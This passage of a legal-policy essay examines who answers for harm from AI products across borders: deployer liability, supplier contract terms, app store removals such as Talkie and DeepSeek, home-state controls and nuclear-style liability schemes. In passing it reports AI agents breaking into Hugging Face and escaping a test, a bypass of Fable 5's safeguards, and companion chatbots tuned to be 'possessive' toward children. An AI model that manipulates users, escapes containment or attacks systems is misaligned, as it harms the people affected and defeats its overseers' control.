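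Both businesses were in a good position to catch the error, because the airline knew its own fares and the two doctors knew their own qualifications. A business can filter out a wrong answer when it knows in advance which answer is wrong. The rulings are weaker authority when a business uses a chatbot because it doesn't know the answer itself.

Even when the deployer is held to what its chatbot says, the companies behind the chatbot can also be liable. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, would divide liability according to each party's design choices. He observes that agency law, under which a business answers for those who act on its behalf, applies easily to deployers, but that it is unclear how it would extend to the company that trained the model. American courts have begun to consider claims against companies further up the supply chain. *Law at the Speed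 of AI* notes that in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a rejected job applicant proceed with a claim that the maker of screening software had acted as the employers' agent.

### Who pays under the contracts

A deployer or maker that has to pay may hope to recover the money from its supplier. Suppliers' standard terms make this difficult. The versions that three American suppliers used in late 2025 compare as follows:

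| | OpenAI, business terms | Anthropic, commercial terms | Meta, Llama 4 licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier covers customer for | Claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property | The same, for paid use | Nothing |
| Customer covers supplier for | Claims over the customer's own application, its inputs or a breach of the terms | Claims over inputs or a breach of the terms | Any claim over the customer's use of the model |
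| Limit on supplier's liability | Fees for the previous 12 months, with exceptions | Fees for the previous 12 months, with exceptions | No warranty, and no payment for lost profits or indirect losses |
| Relevant limits on use | No tailored medical or legal advice without a licensed professional | Professional review before medical or legal advice reaches consumers | Must tell users about known dangers |

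All three contracts would apply California law to a customer in Singapore. The indemnities from OpenAI and Anthropic cover copyright claims, but not claims from people injured by a wrong answer. OpenAI's terms also require the customer to cover those injury claims if they concern the customer's own application.

Suppose an app maker pays its supplier $500 a month and a court orders it to pay an injured user €40,000. Even if the supplier broke the contract, the maker could generally recover no more than $6,000, a year's fees. A supplier that charges less for access to its model therefore has less to pay when something goes wrong. Large customers can negotiate better terms, so small ones carry the most risk for their size.

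Limits on use also shift the cost, because a customer that breaks them may lose its indemnity and have to indemnify the supplier instead. None of the three sets of terms clearly forbids a mushroom app. Meta also doesn't license Llama 4's image-reading models to companies based mainly in the EU, though people there may use products that contain them. A maker in Singapore can therefore build a photo app on Llama 4 and offer it in Germany, but a competitor in Munich cannot.

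These terms weaken the suppliers' own argument. A supplier may well be right that the downstream business is better placed to judge how the AI is used, but standard terms also make that business pay for faults that only the supplier could have found.

### What a deployer can see and control

The main objection to holding deployers responsible is that they can neither see nor control the cause of the harm. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), the legal and computer science researchers Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh describe an "accountability horizon", the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see. A business knows the company it buys from but often not that company's suppliers, and the model's supplier often cannot see who uses it. The paper analyses how these chains work but does not measure how far along them companies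 can see.

The supply-chain map by Cen and colleagues gives some idea of what an outsider can find out. Their program runs monthly Google searches on large model developers, going back to November 2022. A language model then extracts who supplies, funds or owns whom from the news reports, press releases and company blogs they find. Only 4,520 organisations, fewer than half of those on the map, appear in three or more entries. A retailer that wanted to know which model runs inside a small foreign app would probably have to ask the maker and trust the reply.

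A deployer that knows its supplier's name may still know little about the model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores large developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. In its December 2025 edition, 13 companies scored about 40 points on average, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had changed many of the questions and added companies, so the fall does not mean that every developer became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies disclosed least about their computing power and about the two things a deployer would most want to know, their training data and the effects of their models after release.

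The index counts only what companies publish. Under the AI Act, makers are also entitled to confidential documentation from the model supplier, so they may know considerably more than the index suggests. A deployer that buys a finished app has no such right. If the app is high-risk, the maker will have to give the deployer instructions that cover the app's accuracy and known risks. The Act requires nothing similar for other apps.

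The evidence therefore supports the first half of the objection, that deployers usually cannot see the cause. The second half is less convincing, because a business can often prevent harm without knowing the cause. Aesthetify never found out why its chatbot invented medical titles, but it still stopped the false answers. A business can also have a person check the answers, test the product, or limit its uses.

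A deployer that tests a product is likely to catch frequent mistakes but may miss rare ones. If an app mistook the death cap for an edible species as often as the models in Quesma's test did, a business that tried it on ten different death cap photos would have an 84% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. If the app made the mistake only once in a hundred times, that chance would be less than 10%, and the business would need about 300 photos to raise it to 95%. These figures assume that mistakes on different photos are independent. The model supplier could also replace the model the day after the test, and the results might not apply to the new one.

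A deployer can't excuse itself just by saying that AI is unpredictable. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that the legal test is whether a business could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it would happen, and that unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. Few businesses can now claim not to know that chatbots make mistakes.

It makes sense to hold deployers liable for careless choices, such as using a product for a task it is known to do badly or letting people rely on it without a check. It makes much less sense to hold them strictly liable for a rare fault in the model, which they could neither discover nor correct. EU law roughly follows this distinction. The Product Liability Directive makes the maker strictly liable, but not a business that merely uses the product, unless that business also imports the product or sells it under its own brand. National law usually makes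 deployers pay only if they were at fault.

### The mushroom app

The AI Act requires very little of the German retailer. Because the app is not high-risk, Article 26 will not apply to the walks even after December 2027. The retailer must take measures to support its guides' AI literacy, which could reasonably include explaining that the app sometimes confuses deadly species with edible ones. The maker, rather than the retailer, must tell customers that they are dealing with a machine.

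Article 25 does not make the retailer the provider in the own-brand variant either, because each of its three grounds requires the system to be high-risk or become so. The retailer instead takes over the maker's role as provider under the Act's general definition, which covers a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* applies this definition to a business that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model. If the retailer only put its logo on an app the maker had already finished, its status as provider would be less certain.

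The customer's best claim against the retailer comes from ordinary German contract law. She booked a guided walk, so the retailer had to take reasonable care of her safety. If she proves that it failed to, the Civil Code presumes that it was at fault unless it proves otherwise. The retailer is also liable for its guide's carelessness as if for its own. German law does not let a business use standard terms to exclude liability to consumers for negligent injury.

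Her chances against the retailer depend on what the guide told customers on the walk. If he told them to photograph their finds and trust the app, the retailer was probably careless. Health authorities and mushroom experts had publicly warned against relying on such apps, and the retailer could have read those warnings or hired a guide who knows mushrooms without any access to the model. If the guide told everyone to show him each mushroom before eating it and she ignored him, the retailer probably did enough. The Hamm ruling doesn't settle the matter, because it concerned misleading advertising and the false answers came from Aesthetify's own chatbot. The retailer could argue that it only recommended the app and that the answer came from the maker.

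The retailer may also share responsibility for the photos and locations. Fashion ID, a German online clothes shop, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the shop was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. A retailer that lends customers phones with the app installed is in a similar position, but one that only mentions the app probably isn't.

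If the retailer has to pay, it can try to recover some of the money from the maker, but it probably has no contract with the American supplier. The retailer's own liability insurance may be more useful. In the open-weight variant, the retailer has the same duties to the customer, and it may not know that the maker runs its own copy of the model.

A German authority that wants to prevent another poisoning could deal with the retailer quickly, and the retailer would probably stop using the app as soon as it heard about the accident. But that would protect only people on the retailer's walks, because everyone else in Germany could still download the app and get the same wrong answer.

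## Should app stores keep unlawful AI products out?

Apple and Google could stop downloads of an unlawful AI app from their stores throughout Germany. Nearly every smartphone there runs one of their two operating systems, and most people get their apps from the store that came with the phone. A store can withdraw an app in one country or in all of them, often within days, wherever its maker is. A German authority that gets no reply from a maker in Singapore can write to Apple's and Google's EU offices instead.

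App stores inspect apps before listing them, have a contract with every maker, and usually take 15% to 30% of what users pay for digital goods inside an app. Two of the principles Teichmann uses to divide duties, control and benefit, therefore count in favour of giving stores some responsibility.

But a store controls only distribution. Most AI apps send each question to a server, so the maker or its model supplier can change the answers after the store has approved the app. Apple reviewed more than 7.7 million submissions in 2024 and rejected about 1.9 million, but a reviewer can test only a small fraction of the answers a chatbot will give.

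### What the store contracts require

Apple's review guidelines require an app to comply with the law everywhere the maker offers it, and Google's agreement with makers has a similar clause. A maker in Singapore that offers its app in Germany through both stores has therefore promised both companies that the app is lawful there. If it breaks that promise, the companies can remove the app without going to court.

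Both stores base age ratings on a questionnaire the maker fills in. In 2025 Apple introduced new ratings of 13+, 16+ and 18+ and told makers filling in the questionnaire to consider what their chatbots might say. A rating can block a download on a phone with parental controls. Otherwise its effect often depends on the age the user entered.

Since November 2025, Apple has also required makers to disclose when they share personal data with "third-party AI" and to get the user's explicit permission first. This covers an app that sends photos to a model supplier's API, but not one that runs a downloaded model on the maker's own servers, because no third party's AI receives the photos. Google requires makers to declare what data they share, but exempts data sent to a company that processes it on the maker's behalf, as model suppliers often do. Under a separate Google rule for generative AI, users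 must be able to report offensive output from inside the app.

These are promises between companies. Someone injured by an app generally can't sue Apple for failing to enforce its guidelines, and Apple requires app makers to agree that they, not Apple, must handle product liability claims.

### Notices and trader checks under the DSA

The DSA gives outsiders a way to make a store act, which is to notify it of illegal content. Stores don't have to monitor everything they host, and they aren't liable for illegal content they don't know about. But a store can become liable if it learns of the content and doesn't remove it promptly.

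Anyone can make a store aware of an illegal app by sending a notice. The notice must identify the app, explain why it is illegal and normally name the sender. The store must then decide carefully and without undue delay, and tell the sender what it decided. If it removes the app, it must give the maker reasons. Either side can complain to the store and then go to an independent dispute body.

The DSA defines illegal content broadly, including information that breaks EU or national law through its connection with an activity, such as selling a product or providing a service. An app designed to create sexual images of real people without their consent fairly clearly meets this definition, now that the AI Act bans such systems, but it is much harder to decide whether a chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice does.

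An app store can disagree with a notice, because a notice is not an order. Some authorities can also issue orders. Under EU market surveillance law, for example, authorities can require an online service to take down a listing when a product poses a serious risk and there is no other effective way to address it.

The DSA also requires stores to identify traders before letting them offer apps to consumers in the EU. The store must collect the trader's name, address, phone number, email address, proof of identity, payment details and any company registration number. The trader must also promise to offer only products and services that comply with EU law. The store must make its best efforts to check the information, but only against free official databases or documents from the trader, and it must show customers the trader's contact details.

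Apple enforced this rule on 17 February 2025 by removing apps whose makers had not said whether they were traders. The analytics company Appfigures found that more than 135,000 apps disappeared from the EU store within about two days. Few regulators could enforce a paperwork rule against so many foreign companies that fast.

If a store learns that a trader has sold something illegal, it must also tell consumers who bought it in the previous six months and explain how they can seek redress. This could help people who still have a dangerous app on their phones. But the rule refers to consumers who "purchased" the product or service, so it may not help those who downloaded a free app.

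### Three regulators and DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. The company, based in Hangzhou, stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China. Regulators in Italy, South Korea and Germany objected, and the app stores' role differed in each country.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January what data it collected and where it stored them. By the next day, the app was gone from both app stores in Italy. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante ordered it to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The app had disappeared before this order, although the order is often credited with the removal. The service remained relevant enough in Italy that the competition authority opened a case in June about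 whether DeepSeek properly warned users that its answers could be false.

DeepSeek reached an agreement with South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission. It appointed a local agent and admitted that it had not fully considered Korean law, then suspended new downloads from both app stores on 15 February. People could still use the website or an app they had already installed, so the commission advised them not to type in personal information. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without consent, including sending what they typed to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

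In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from the German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June she used the DSA to notify Apple and Google that the app was illegal content. She argued that DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data received protection in China equivalent to the EU's. Google said it was reviewing the notice. Weeks later, Germans could still download the app from both stores.

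Kamp was the only one of the three regulators who asked the stores to decide for themselves that an app was illegal, and her request had the least visible effect. The stores have a respectable legal argument. The illegal act she described was the transfer of data, which happens after someone installs the app, and nothing in the app's listing or code is necessarily unlawful. Kamp could answer that the DSA's definition of illegal content covers information connected with an unlawful service, which seems the better reading. But to agree with her, Apple and Google would have had to judge Chinese surveillance law, and no court had ruled on DeepSeek's transfers. The GDPR lets her give orders to companies that process personal data, but the stores were not processing the data in DeepSeek's chats.

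The Korean result helped users most, because DeepSeek changed its conduct. The suspension gave the company a reason to cooperate, since cooperating could get its app back into the stores, but it would not have given a reason to a company that didn't care about the Korean market.

### The removal of Talkie

Talkie is an app for chatting with invented characters, often romantically. Its parent company, MiniMax, is in Shanghai, but eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the developer as Subsup, in Singapore. The app and its website had about 11 million monthly users in October 2026, according to *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Both stores rated the app 18+, but users could state their own age.

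Many of Talkie's users were children. A survey by the Australian regulator found that about 50,000 Australians aged 10 to 17 had used it, according to Faisal's *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (2026). In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom found that about 3% of children aged 8 to 14 visited Talkie in one month, according to 凤凰网's *苹果紧急出手，超5000万下载量的AI聊天软件，竟把12岁女孩骂哭了* (2026).

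On 25 November 2026, Australia's ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit, published a joint investigation that included accounts from parents in Australia and the United States. One mother found that when her 12-year-old daughter asked a character for the nastiest thing it could say, it told her she was worthless. When the girl said she was crying, it called her beautiful and said she belonged to it, according to 凤凰网. Another mother learned that her daughters, aged 10 and 13, had been using Talkie on a second phone and deleting it after every session. The older girl had been role-playing sexual scenes daily.

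The reporters also obtained company documents. Faisal reports that MiniMax aimed to "continuously deepen emotional bonds" with users, and that its engineers were to penalise chatbots that failed to keep a conversation going in testing. Code that MiniMax had published instructed characters to be "close, protective, and possessive". This evidence makes it harder to blame the conversations on a few badly behaved, user-created characters. MiniMax did not respond to the ABC's questions.

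Apple removed Talkie worldwide after the reporters approached it for comment, citing sexual content, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026) dates the removal to 25 November, the day the story came out. But the tracking site CompanionHunt, which Faisal cites, recorded the app's disappearance from all 51 of its national storefronts on 17 and 18 November. The earlier dates fit better with 凤凰网's account, in which Talkie disappeared the day after the reporters sent Apple their evidence.

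The other ways of reaching Talkie stayed open longer. Cedar News' *AI companion app blocked in Australia after ABC investigation* (2026) reported that the company then restricted its website in two countries.

| Way of reaching Talkie | What happened |
|---|---|
| Apple's App Store | Gone worldwide, probably by 18 November |
| Google Play, with more than 50 million downloads | Still available on 24 November |
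| Copies already on iPhones | Still working on 25 November |
| Website | Open on 25 November; blocked in Australia and the UK by 27 November |

Apple had removed Talkie before. The app disappeared from the US store in 2024, and the company blamed "technical reasons", Chen reported at the time in *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store*. Prokerala attributes the removal to objectionable user-created content. MiniMax released a new version in 2025, and Apple accepted it.

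The case supports both sides of the argument. Once Apple had the evidence, it acted in about a day, in 51 markets, against a Chinese group selling through a Singapore company. No court could have done that. But Apple had readmitted an app it had already removed once, and it looked again only because journalists prompted it to.

Store review has also failed with other AI apps. In early November 2026, Apple removed 19 apps after outside investigators found that they hid tools for making sexually abusive deepfakes behind ordinary features, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps hid abusive deepfake tools from reviewers* (2026). The apps' makers had designed them to look harmless during review.

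### US state laws on age

Several US states want app stores to check users' ages instead of relying on apps to ask. Utah passed the first such law in March 2025. Under the Utah, Texas and Louisiana laws, a store must verify each user's age group, link a minor's account to a parent's, and get the parent's consent before the minor downloads an app. It must also tell the app's maker the user's age group. Talkie's maker would then have known the age group of a 12-year-old user, whatever age she had typed into the app.

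Under California's lighter system, an adult who sets up a child's device enters the child's age, and the operating system or app store sends apps an age signal. The law does not require identity documents or a parent's consent for each download.

| State | Start date in the law as signed in 2025 | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2026 for most duties; 31 December 2026 for private lawsuits | The state; minors and parents can also sue |
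| Texas | 1 January 2026 | The state, and consumers under its consumer law |
| Louisiana | 1 July 2026 | The state |
| California | 1 January 2027 | The state |

The Texas law was the first to receive a court ruling. A trade association whose members include Apple and Google challenged it, as did a group of students. On 23 December 2025, nine days before the law was due to take effect, federal judge Robert Pitman blocked it with a preliminary injunction. He held that it probably violated the constitutional right to free speech, and compared it to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door and require a parent's consent before a teenager could go in or buy a book. Texas appealed.

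The state's best precedent is a June 2025 Supreme Court decision that let Texas require age checks on pornography sites. The precedent is imperfect because those sites carry material that states may lawfully keep from children, while most of what an app store carries is maps, games, newspapers and the like. A law limited to apps rated 18+ would be easier to defend and would still have covered Talkie.

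Meta, Snap, X and many child-safety campaigners supported the store laws. Apple and Google opposed the Texas version, and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, phoned the governor about it. Apple objects that a store would have to collect sensitive data from everyone, even people who only want a weather app. Google and Meta both backed California's law. The companies' positions closely follow their interests, since a social network would rather have Apple check ages than do it itself. That doesn't make either argument wrong, and one check by the store seems less intrusive than a separate check by each app.

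When an app is foreign, these laws have the advantage of putting the duty on a company the state can take action against, but they would not affect Talkie's website.

### What a removal leaves undone

Removing an app from a store does not compensate the people it harmed. If the maker is small, removal can leave a victim worse off, because the app's income may be the only money available to pay her. Utah's law is unusual in letting families sue over breaches of the store rules themselves. In the EU, platforms are liable under product liability law only in narrow circumstances.

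Installed copies are a bigger problem for safety, because the people most at risk after a removal are those who already use the app. Apple and Google can disable apps remotely, but they have treated this as a measure against malicious software, and users would have good reason to worry if it became routine. Companies that run an app's servers can do more. If the app depends on a model supplier's API, the supplier can cut off access for every installed copy.

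Users can also bypass the stores by opening a website or, on Android, by installing a file from elsewhere. Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act has required Apple to let iPhone owners in the EU use rival app marketplaces. Apple still checks those apps for malware and some other threats but does not apply its full content rules to them. EU competition law is thus weakening a control that regulators use under the Digital Services Act. This makes little difference to most users so far. Many people will not look for an app that is missing from the store, and an app that depends on impulse downloads will lose most of its new users if it is removed.

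The objection about private power is more serious. A store can end a maker's business in a country without a hearing, and its own interests may affect how it applies its rules. In January 2026 three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and its chatbot Grok, which people were using to make sexual images of women and children. Both stores kept the apps. They would probably have been less patient with a four-person company in Singapore. The DSA partly addresses this problem by requiring stores to give reasons and allow appeals, but only within the EU.

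Governments can misuse the same control. In 2022 Apple removed 1,474 apps at governments' request, 1,435 of them in China. In 2023, shortly before China's rules on generative AI took effect, Apple took more than 100 chatbot apps out of its Chinese store. In April 2024 it removed WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram from that store after China's internet regulator ordered it to. Democracies make such requests too. In October 2025 the US Justice Department asked Apple to remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, and Apple removed it without a court order.

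Apple's usual answer is that it follows the law in every country where it operates. Someone who wants it to obey Kamp can't easily object to this in principle. It is better to distinguish government demands by their procedure. An order that a court can review, gives public reasons and covers only one country's storefront does limited damage if it is wrong. An informal request to a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government has none of these safeguards. By that standard, the DSA's notices also need care, because a store that fears liability may find it cheaper to remove a small app than to examine the complaint.

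Stores are therefore best placed to carry out decisions that others have made. They can also reasonably enforce simple rules when they can see the breach themselves, such as a trader's failure to list an address. They are much worse at judging disputed questions of law, and letting them remove apps based on their own answers to those questions gives them a power that nobody voted to give them.

### Hosts of open-weight models

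Sites that host open-weight models are somewhat like app stores. Hugging Face hosts millions of these models, and GitHub and Alibaba's ModelScope host many more. A host can take down a model or require users to accept conditions before downloading it. The DSA's rules on notices apply to hosts that offer their services in the EU, but its trader checks generally don't, because most people who publish models aren't selling anything to consumers.

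Hosts have sometimes cut off access to a model. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model its creator had trained on posts from a notoriously offensive message board, but people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times.

Removing a model from a hosting site is a much weaker control than removing an app from a store, because other people can upload copies of the model. In August 2024 Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, and other users soon offered the same weights on the same site. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies. The news site 404 Media then found that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Removal also does little to stop product makers who already have the model. New users of an app have to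 get it from the store, but a maker needs to download a model only once and can then use it in products for years.

A model's lawfulness is also harder to judge than an app's. A general model can write a recipe or a threat, and a host can't tell from the weights which one a customer wants. Notices make sense for models with a single unlawful purpose, such as imitating a particular woman in pornography. For a general model with a few dangerous weaknesses, a host can do little more than pass on warnings, but posting one on the download page would take almost no effort and would reach new makers.

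A host that runs a model on its own servers can also switch it off, as a supplier can with a model it offers through an API.

### The mushroom app

After the poisoning, the customer or a German authority could send both stores a notice under the DSA. Whoever sent it would have to explain why the app is illegal, which is difficult because the AI Act doesn't require this app to be accurate. The notice would have a clearer legal basis if the maker had unlawfully sent customers' locations abroad, so it might be easier to get the app removed for mishandling data than for the near-fatal poisoning.

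The General Product Safety Regulation would fill this gap if it covers apps. An authority could then order the stores to remove the app as a dangerous product. The stores would have two working days to comply with the order and three to deal with an ordinary notice about the app's safety.

Apple's guidelines offer a simpler route, because they let it reject an app that risks physical harm without a finding that the app is illegal. This discretion would help the customer here, though it is also what makes stores' power worrying. She could not use the guidelines to force Apple to act.

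The listing would at least help her lawyer, since it must show the maker's address and contact details in Singapore. In the own-brand variant, the listing would probably name the German retailer as the trader, and the authority could order the retailer to withdraw the app without involving the stores.

Removing the app from stores would protect people who hadn't yet downloaded it, but it would not affect phones that already had it, including any that the retailer lends out on its walks. In the main version, the US supplier could make those copies useless by cutting off the maker's API access. In the open-weight variant, taking the model off Hugging Face would not disable the app, because the maker has its own copy of the model. Only the maker, or a company that rents servers to it, could stop the app from answering.

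## Should the company's home state or an international scheme answer?

The case for relying on a company's home state, where it has its offices, staff and money, is that only that state can inspect the company, seize its assets and stop its product at the source. Singapore could order the mushroom app's maker to switch off its servers, which would stop every copy of the app at once. Police there can search the maker's office, and a court can freeze its bank account and question its directors. German officials can do none of this in Singapore without help.

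But a home state may not want to use these powers to help foreigners. The company pays taxes and employs voters there, unlike the people it harms abroad. The actions of China, the United States and California in 2026 give some idea of whom home states protect.

### China's rules on companion apps

MiniMax, the Shanghai company behind Talkie, runs a similar app for Chinese users called Xingye. The two apps brought in more than 60% of MiniMax's income in 2024, according to The Express Tribune. On 15 July 2026, new Chinese rules took effect for AI services that imitate a person and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Under these rules, which the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa has translated in full (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026), Xingye may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and it needs a parent's consent before offering any other companion to a child under 14. If a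 user seems about to harm themselves, Xingye must step in and contact their guardian or emergency contact.

MiniMax must also assess the app's safety and report to the provincial regulator, including when the app reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Officials can inspect the company on site, summon its head and order it to stop the service. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when someone's health has suffered, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). ByteDance and Alibaba were evidently worried about more than the fines, because they disabled humanlike characters in their apps in response to the rules.

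These rules did not cover Talkie, because Article 2 limits them to services for the public inside China. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* pointed out that the December 2025 draft left out products for overseas users. Jiang's (2026) *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* reported that the regulator described the final rules the same way when it published them. Latham & Watkins add that the rules don't address foreign providers and probably don't apply to them, and Talkie's listed developer is in Singapore. MiniMax could therefore no longer lawfully provide a virtual boyfriend to a 12-year-old in Shanghai, but a 12-year-old in Sydney could get one by lying about her age until Apple removed the app and the company blocked its website in Australia.

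The EU also allows exports of AI systems that it bans at home. The AI Act bans some systems, such as software that reads employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A company in Milan may still sell that software to an employer in Dubai, as long as nobody uses the output in the EU. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed extending the bans to exports, but the final text left this out.

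People in other countries might not want all of a company's home-state law to apply to them. Article 8 of the Chinese rules forbids content that encourages suicide, but also content that goes against "core socialist values". If the rules also applied to MiniMax's products abroad, parents in Sydney would get the censorship along with the child protection.

A more modest duty would avoid this. Under the Rotterdam Convention of 1998, a country that has banned a chemical must notify another country before its companies export the chemical there. If a similar rule had covered AI, China would have had to tell Australia in July that it had banned virtual partners for children, and that a Chinese group was offering them to Australians. Australia could then have decided for itself what to do.

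### The US export controls on Anthropic

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly a home state can stop a product everywhere. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all its customers to be sure of complying. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality.

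The government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the result as a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find.

Outsiders could not easily judge who was right. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department probably relied on rules that let it impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. He doubts that using a model on a server in the United States counts as an export at all. In January the House of Representatives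 had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the controls already covered such access.

On 26 June the government allowed a restricted release of Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, argues that Washington now licenses the most powerful models through a system that is "voluntary" in name only.

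This was home-state control at its fastest, but its purpose was to protect American security, and it shut out foreigners. They included cyber defenders in partner countries, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. A hospital in Leeds whose software ran on Fable 5 would have lost it overnight and had nobody to appeal to. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) interpreted this as a message to the rest of the world not to build its future on American AI. This is a real drawback of relying on home states, because a government that can stop a dangerous model can just as easily stop a useful one for reasons that have nothing to do with its users.

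### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California is using ordinary state law. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) calls the attack foreseeable and one of at least 80 incidents. Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the public, and of breaking California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards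 and published detailed reports.

If California wins, people abroad will benefit without doing anything. An agent that escapes from a test in San Francisco can attack a computer in Nairobi as easily as one in Oakland, so an order to contain tests more securely protects people in both cities. The Chinese rules, by contrast, govern what a company offers people in one country, and the company can offer something different elsewhere. Home-state control is therefore most useful to foreigners when it governs how a company builds and tests its models.

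The lawsuit also shows that inspecting a company can be hard even at home. Bonta served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on 30 September. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). These are allegations, and a California court can order OpenAI to hand over more. But if California's attorney general needs a lawsuit to find out what happened, a regulator in a small country has little chance of finding out alone.

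### Liability under the draft SAFE AI Act

Unlike California's lawsuit, the SAFE AI Act proposed in the US Congress would deal with compensation. The act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could protect people everywhere, as could the changes California wants.

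It is much less certain whether foreign victims could claim. A third party can live anywhere, and foreigners can generally sue in American courts. But those courts presume that a law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the EU and many of its member states sued an American tobacco group under a US law against organised crime. The Supreme Court held that the law covered some conduct abroad, but that private claimants still had to prove an injury inside the United States. A judge could read the SAFE AI Act the same way. A clinic in Accra would then have no claim under it if an American AI agent wiped its records. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that extends the liability to injuries abroad, but it might hesitate to expose American companies to claims from around the world.

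A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, would go further. It would make the developers of the most powerful models strictly liable and let injured people sue them, including in class actions. It would also void contracts that force others to indemnify such a developer. Standard terms like OpenAI's, which require a small app maker to cover its supplier for claims about the app, could then no longer shift those losses to the maker. This bill, too, would help foreigners injured in their own countries only if it covers injuries abroad.

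### How nuclear liability works

An international scheme would not depend on one country's goodwill. Governments built one for nuclear power, mainly through the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963. Tran examines these conventions in the most detail as a possible model for AI.

Suppose a reactor in Belgium releases radiation and a farmer in Germany loses her harvest. Both countries belong to the Paris Convention.

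- Liability is strict.
- The farmer claims against the plant's operator and nobody else, even if another company supplied a faulty valve. Lawyers call this channelling.
- Belgian courts hear all the claims, from victims in every member country, and the other members have to recognise the judgments.
- The operator must have insurance or other financial security, so the money exists before the accident.
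- If the claims exceed the operator's share, public funds pay more.

The Paris Convention and its supplement, the Brussels Convention, provide three layers of compensation for nuclear accidents. The operator covers at least €700 million, the country where the plant stands adds €500 million, and all the member countries together add €300 million, for a total of €1.5 billion. A country may cap its operators' liability at €700 million, set a higher cap, or set none, as Germany does. People generally have ten years to claim for property damage and thirty for injury or death, because radiation can take decades to cause cancer.

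A nuclear operator must pay for an accident even if terrorists or an earthquake caused it. Tran writes that the operator must also pay if war caused it, but Article 9 of the Paris Convention still exempts the operator in that case.

During the drafting of the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, Germany and Austria objected that channelling all liability to the operator would let a careless supplier escape responsibility while a blameless operator paid. The convention's defenders accepted that injustice because victims would know exactly whom to sue.

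### Why AI is harder to fit into such a scheme

A nuclear reactor has one licensed operator, but an AI product may have several companies that could fill that role. If the law directed all claims to the maker, many would fall on small firms that could not pay them. Tran thinks identifying the right company in such a scattered industry may be close to impossible.

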